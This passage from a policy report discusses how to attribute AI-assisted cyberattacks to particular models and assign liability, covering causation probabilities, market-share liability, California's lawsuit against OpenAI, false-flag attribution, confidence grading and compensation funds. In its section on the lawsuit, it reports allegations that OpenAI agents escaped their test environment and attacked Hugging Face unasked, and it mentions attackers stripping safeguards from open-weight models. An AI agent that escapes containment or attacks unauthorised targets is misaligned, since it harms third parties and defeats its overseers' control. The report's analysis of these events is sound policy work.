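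These uncertainties multiply. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the attacker used the model, an 80% chance that its help led to the harm if so, and a 60% chance that better safeguards would have prevented the harm if both are true. The chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 34%. Courts generally consider each point separately, and each is more likely than not, so the victim could win even though better safeguards probably would not have prevented the harm. This problem, which legal scholars call the conjunction paradox, is a good reason for courts to require stronger proof of which model was used than "more likely than not".

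With a hosted model, the provider's transcript can help with all three points. It may show that the model wrote the program that stole the data, and that the provider ignored a warning about the account. With an open-weight model, stronger refusals might have made no difference because the attacker could have removed them. The victim would then have to argue that the developer should not have published the weights, and the court would need to know what the attacker would have used without them.

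This is the same comparison as in marginal risk, and it can leave every victim without compensation. In the earlier invented example, 40 attackers used one open-weight model, and 8 of them would have failed without it. If nobody can tell which 8, each victim can show only a 20% chance that the attack would have failed without the release. All 40 victims would lose in court, although the release caused 8 successful attacks. If the developer instead had to pay each victim 20% of the loss, and the losses were equal, the total paid would equal the losses from 8 attacks.

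Courts have a precedent for dividing liability when a victim can't identify whose product caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken, although she could not say which company had made it. Each company could be liable according to its share of the market. But the companies had sold essentially the same drug, whereas language models differ greatly in what they will do and how well they do it. A court would also need to know each model's share of attacks, and nobody has reliable figures for that.

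De Gregorio objects that broad duties of "reasonable care" place a disproportionate burden on open-weight developers, who can't see or control how people use their models. This is a strong objection to holding developers responsible for failing to stop a particular user, but a weaker one for decisions before release, because developers know in advance that they will lose control. De Gregorio suggests protecting developers from liability if they follow good practice in testing, disclosure and release. That would give developers a clear standard but leave some victims with no one to compensate them.

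### California's suit against OpenAI

California knew whose records to demand without having to prove which company's models attacked Hugging Face. Within a week of Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI had named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as among those involved, according to KQED. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had served a subpoena on OpenAI.

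California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) gives the legal grounds as the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public. The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, return money that people and organisations lost, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices the state considers risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

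The dispute is about what OpenAI knew and whether it took enough care. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections during testing and ignored signs, weeks earlier, that its agents had escaped their test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests but refused to provide full details. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state's claims are still allegations, and much of the evidence that could settle them is in OpenAI's records.

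If the hospital's attacker had used an unidentified open-weight model on private hardware, the state would have had no obvious company to subpoena. It could have asked every large host to search its logs, but they would have found nothing. If investigators later identified the model, its developer could truthfully say it had no record of the attack and that the attacker might have removed the model's safeguards. California's main argument against OpenAI, that the company ran dangerous models with too little protection, would not apply to a developer that had never run the copy used in the attack.

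The suit could also discourage other companies from disclosing such incidents. Courts and regulators could reduce this problem by penalizing companies less if they disclose promptly and more if they conceal an incident.

Congress is considering a more direct rule in the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the act as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. As of 4 December it was not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The liability rule would suit the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents attacked a company that OpenAI had not asked them to attack. It suits ordinary crime less well, because an attacker who tells a model to rob a hospital intends the result. The rule's reach would therefore depend largely on whose intentions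 the final text refers to, but in either case the victim would still have to identify the model.

Representative Lori Trahan has proposed another bill, the CLAIM Act, to help third parties bring claims against AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for liability rules after the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. The directive would have let courts presume in some cases that a developer's fault led to an AI system's output. But the victim would still have had to show that the output caused the damage, which is very hard without knowing which system produced it.

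### The cost of naming the wrong model

Naming the wrong model can do more damage than naming none. If investigators blame a proprietary model for an attack that used an open-weight one, the provider may make its model refuse more requests, which would inconvenience defenders without affecting the attacker. Desai and colleagues showed how easy this mistake is to make, using two open-weight models whose texts resemble Claude's. If investigators instead blame an open-weight model for an attack that used a hosted one, a government could restrict the release of weights when closing the attacker's account would have stopped the attack.

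Naming a model can also lead people to blame its country of origin. "A DeepSeek attack" sounds like an attack by China, although anyone can use DeepSeek's models. A government that imposed sanctions on this basis might punish a country that was not involved and give the real attacker a reason to use the same model again to misdirect blame.

Attackers have left false trails before. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of its code matched software from North Korea's Lazarus Group, but the security company Kaspersky showed that someone had forged the match. American prosecutors later charged officers of Unit 74455 of Russia's GRU over the attack. Framing an AI developer is easier, because an attacker can write a false model name in a settings file in seconds.

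How sure someone needs to be depends on what they plan to do. If a mistaken action costs *C* and a correct one brings a benefit *B*, the action is worthwhile when the probability of being right exceeds

*C* / (*C* + *B*).

Investigators can be less certain when they ask a host to preserve its records than when they publicly blame a developer, because a mistaken request does less harm. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a mistaken request does 1 unit of harm and a correct one brings 20 units of benefit. Even a 5% chance that the host has the transcript is then enough to justify asking. If publicly blaming a developer does 30 units of harm when it is wrong and brings 10 units of benefit when it is right, investigators should be at least 75% sure. The same evidence can therefore justify asking DeepSeek to preserve its records without justifying a public accusation against it.

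### Grading each part of a finding

Intelligence agencies already grade their confidence when they name an attacker. *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes three levels. High confidence means the agencies have no reasonable doubt and see no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, and the case for any alternative is only circumstantial. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence points one way, but there are significant gaps.

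Model attribution needs a separate grade for each part, because strong evidence about the model can come with weak evidence about the access route. Suppose that the hospital's investigators find a server the attacker had rented. It holds a transcript whose commands match the hospital's logs to the second. The settings name DeepSeek V4-Flash and a model server on the same machine, but someone has deleted the model files. Their finding might look like this:

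| Question | Finding | Confidence | Evidence and main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a model direct the attack? | Yes | High | The transcript matches the hospital's logs, including several unusual file names |
| Which model family? | DeepSeek V4 | Moderate | The settings name it, and a downloaded copy gives similar replies to the same prompts; another model trained on its answers might write alike |
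| Which exact version? | V4-Flash, possibly altered | Low | Only the settings distinguish it from related versions |
| How did the attacker reach it? | On the rented machine | Moderate | The machine had enough memory and its processors were busy during the attack; the model server could still have forwarded some requests |
| What happened to the safeguards? | Removed from the weights | Low | The model accepted six openly criminal requests; an unaltered copy might have accepted them too |
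| Who was the attacker? | No finding | None | The rental account used a stolen identity |

The low grade for the safeguards matters because the British AI Security Institute found that even an unaltered copy of the larger V4-Pro only occasionally refused hacking tasks. Investigators could raise or lower that grade by repeatedly giving the same six requests to an unaltered copy of V4-Flash. If it refused nearly all of them, removal of the safeguards or a jailbreak would be much more likely, and the transcript should show whether the attacker had tried a jailbreak.

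A regulator could count this case as probable private use of an open-weight model. The hospital could ask the cloud company to keep the machine's disk and rental records. But the finding would be a poor basis for suing DeepSeek, since it doesn't show that better safeguards would have stopped the attack. Readers couldn't tell from a single label such as "DeepSeek attack, moderate confidence" which of these actions the finding supports.

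### Rules that work without the model's name

A duty to preserve evidence would help most in the first days after an attack. Under the US Stored Communications Act, the government can require providers of communications and remote computing services to keep records they already have for 90 days, and can extend this for another 90. Victims can't make such a request directly. Lawmakers could let them trigger a shorter hold, perhaps for two weeks, by giving a host the time of the attack and a few traces to search for. The rule should also cover cloud companies that rent out machines, because a rented machine's disk may hold the only record of a model the attacker ran privately. A hold on particular records would intrude less on other customers than requiring hosts to keep everyone's prompts, but it wouldn't preserve evidence on a computer in the attacker's home.

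Reports that allow "model unknown" as an answer should come mainly from victims, who learn of the attack first. The EU's NIS2 Directive already requires hospitals and other important organisations to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month, whatever tools the attacker used. Governments could add separate fields for signs of AI use, the model, the access route and the safeguards, and accept "unknown" in each. A victim could then update the report if a host found a matching transcript months later.

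California's reporting system would need only modest changes. SB 53 requires the form to ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model, but not for the model's name. Yet a victim can hardly explain why an incident qualifies without knowing whether the model exceeded the computing threshold. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Accepting incomplete reports would help, as long as officials check them. The state's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will contain only anonymised totals, so they should include the number of incidents in which nobody identified the model.

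**Liability without fault** lets people claim for a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies this rule to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must still identify the product and normally show that its defect caused the damage, although courts can ease the burden of proof in complex cases. The directive protects individuals, so the hospital could not claim for its own losses, and it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The rule would help a patient with a transcript from a known model far more than one whose attacker left no trace of which model was used.

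**A compensation fund** could pay victims even if nobody identified the model. The United States has a fund, financed largely by a tax on oil, that can pay to clean up spills whose source is unknown. An AI fund could collect a levy from developers and hosts, pay victims promptly, and recover the money from anyone investigators later found responsible. But a levy on revenue would collect little from companies that give their weights away, and nothing from foreign developers outside the government's reach. Careful companies would also pay for attacks that careless ones had made easier.

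The fund would also have to decide whether victims must prove that the attacker used AI. If it required proof, Mittwald's customers might get nothing, because the only evidence of AI use the company has published is the speed of the attack. If it didn't, AI companies would pay for attacks that had nothing to do with their products. A fund for all serious cyberattacks, financed partly by AI companies and partly by other software makers or taxpayers, would avoid that dispute. It should require claimants to have taken basic security measures, such as installing critical updates promptly, so that organisations still have a reason to protect themselves.
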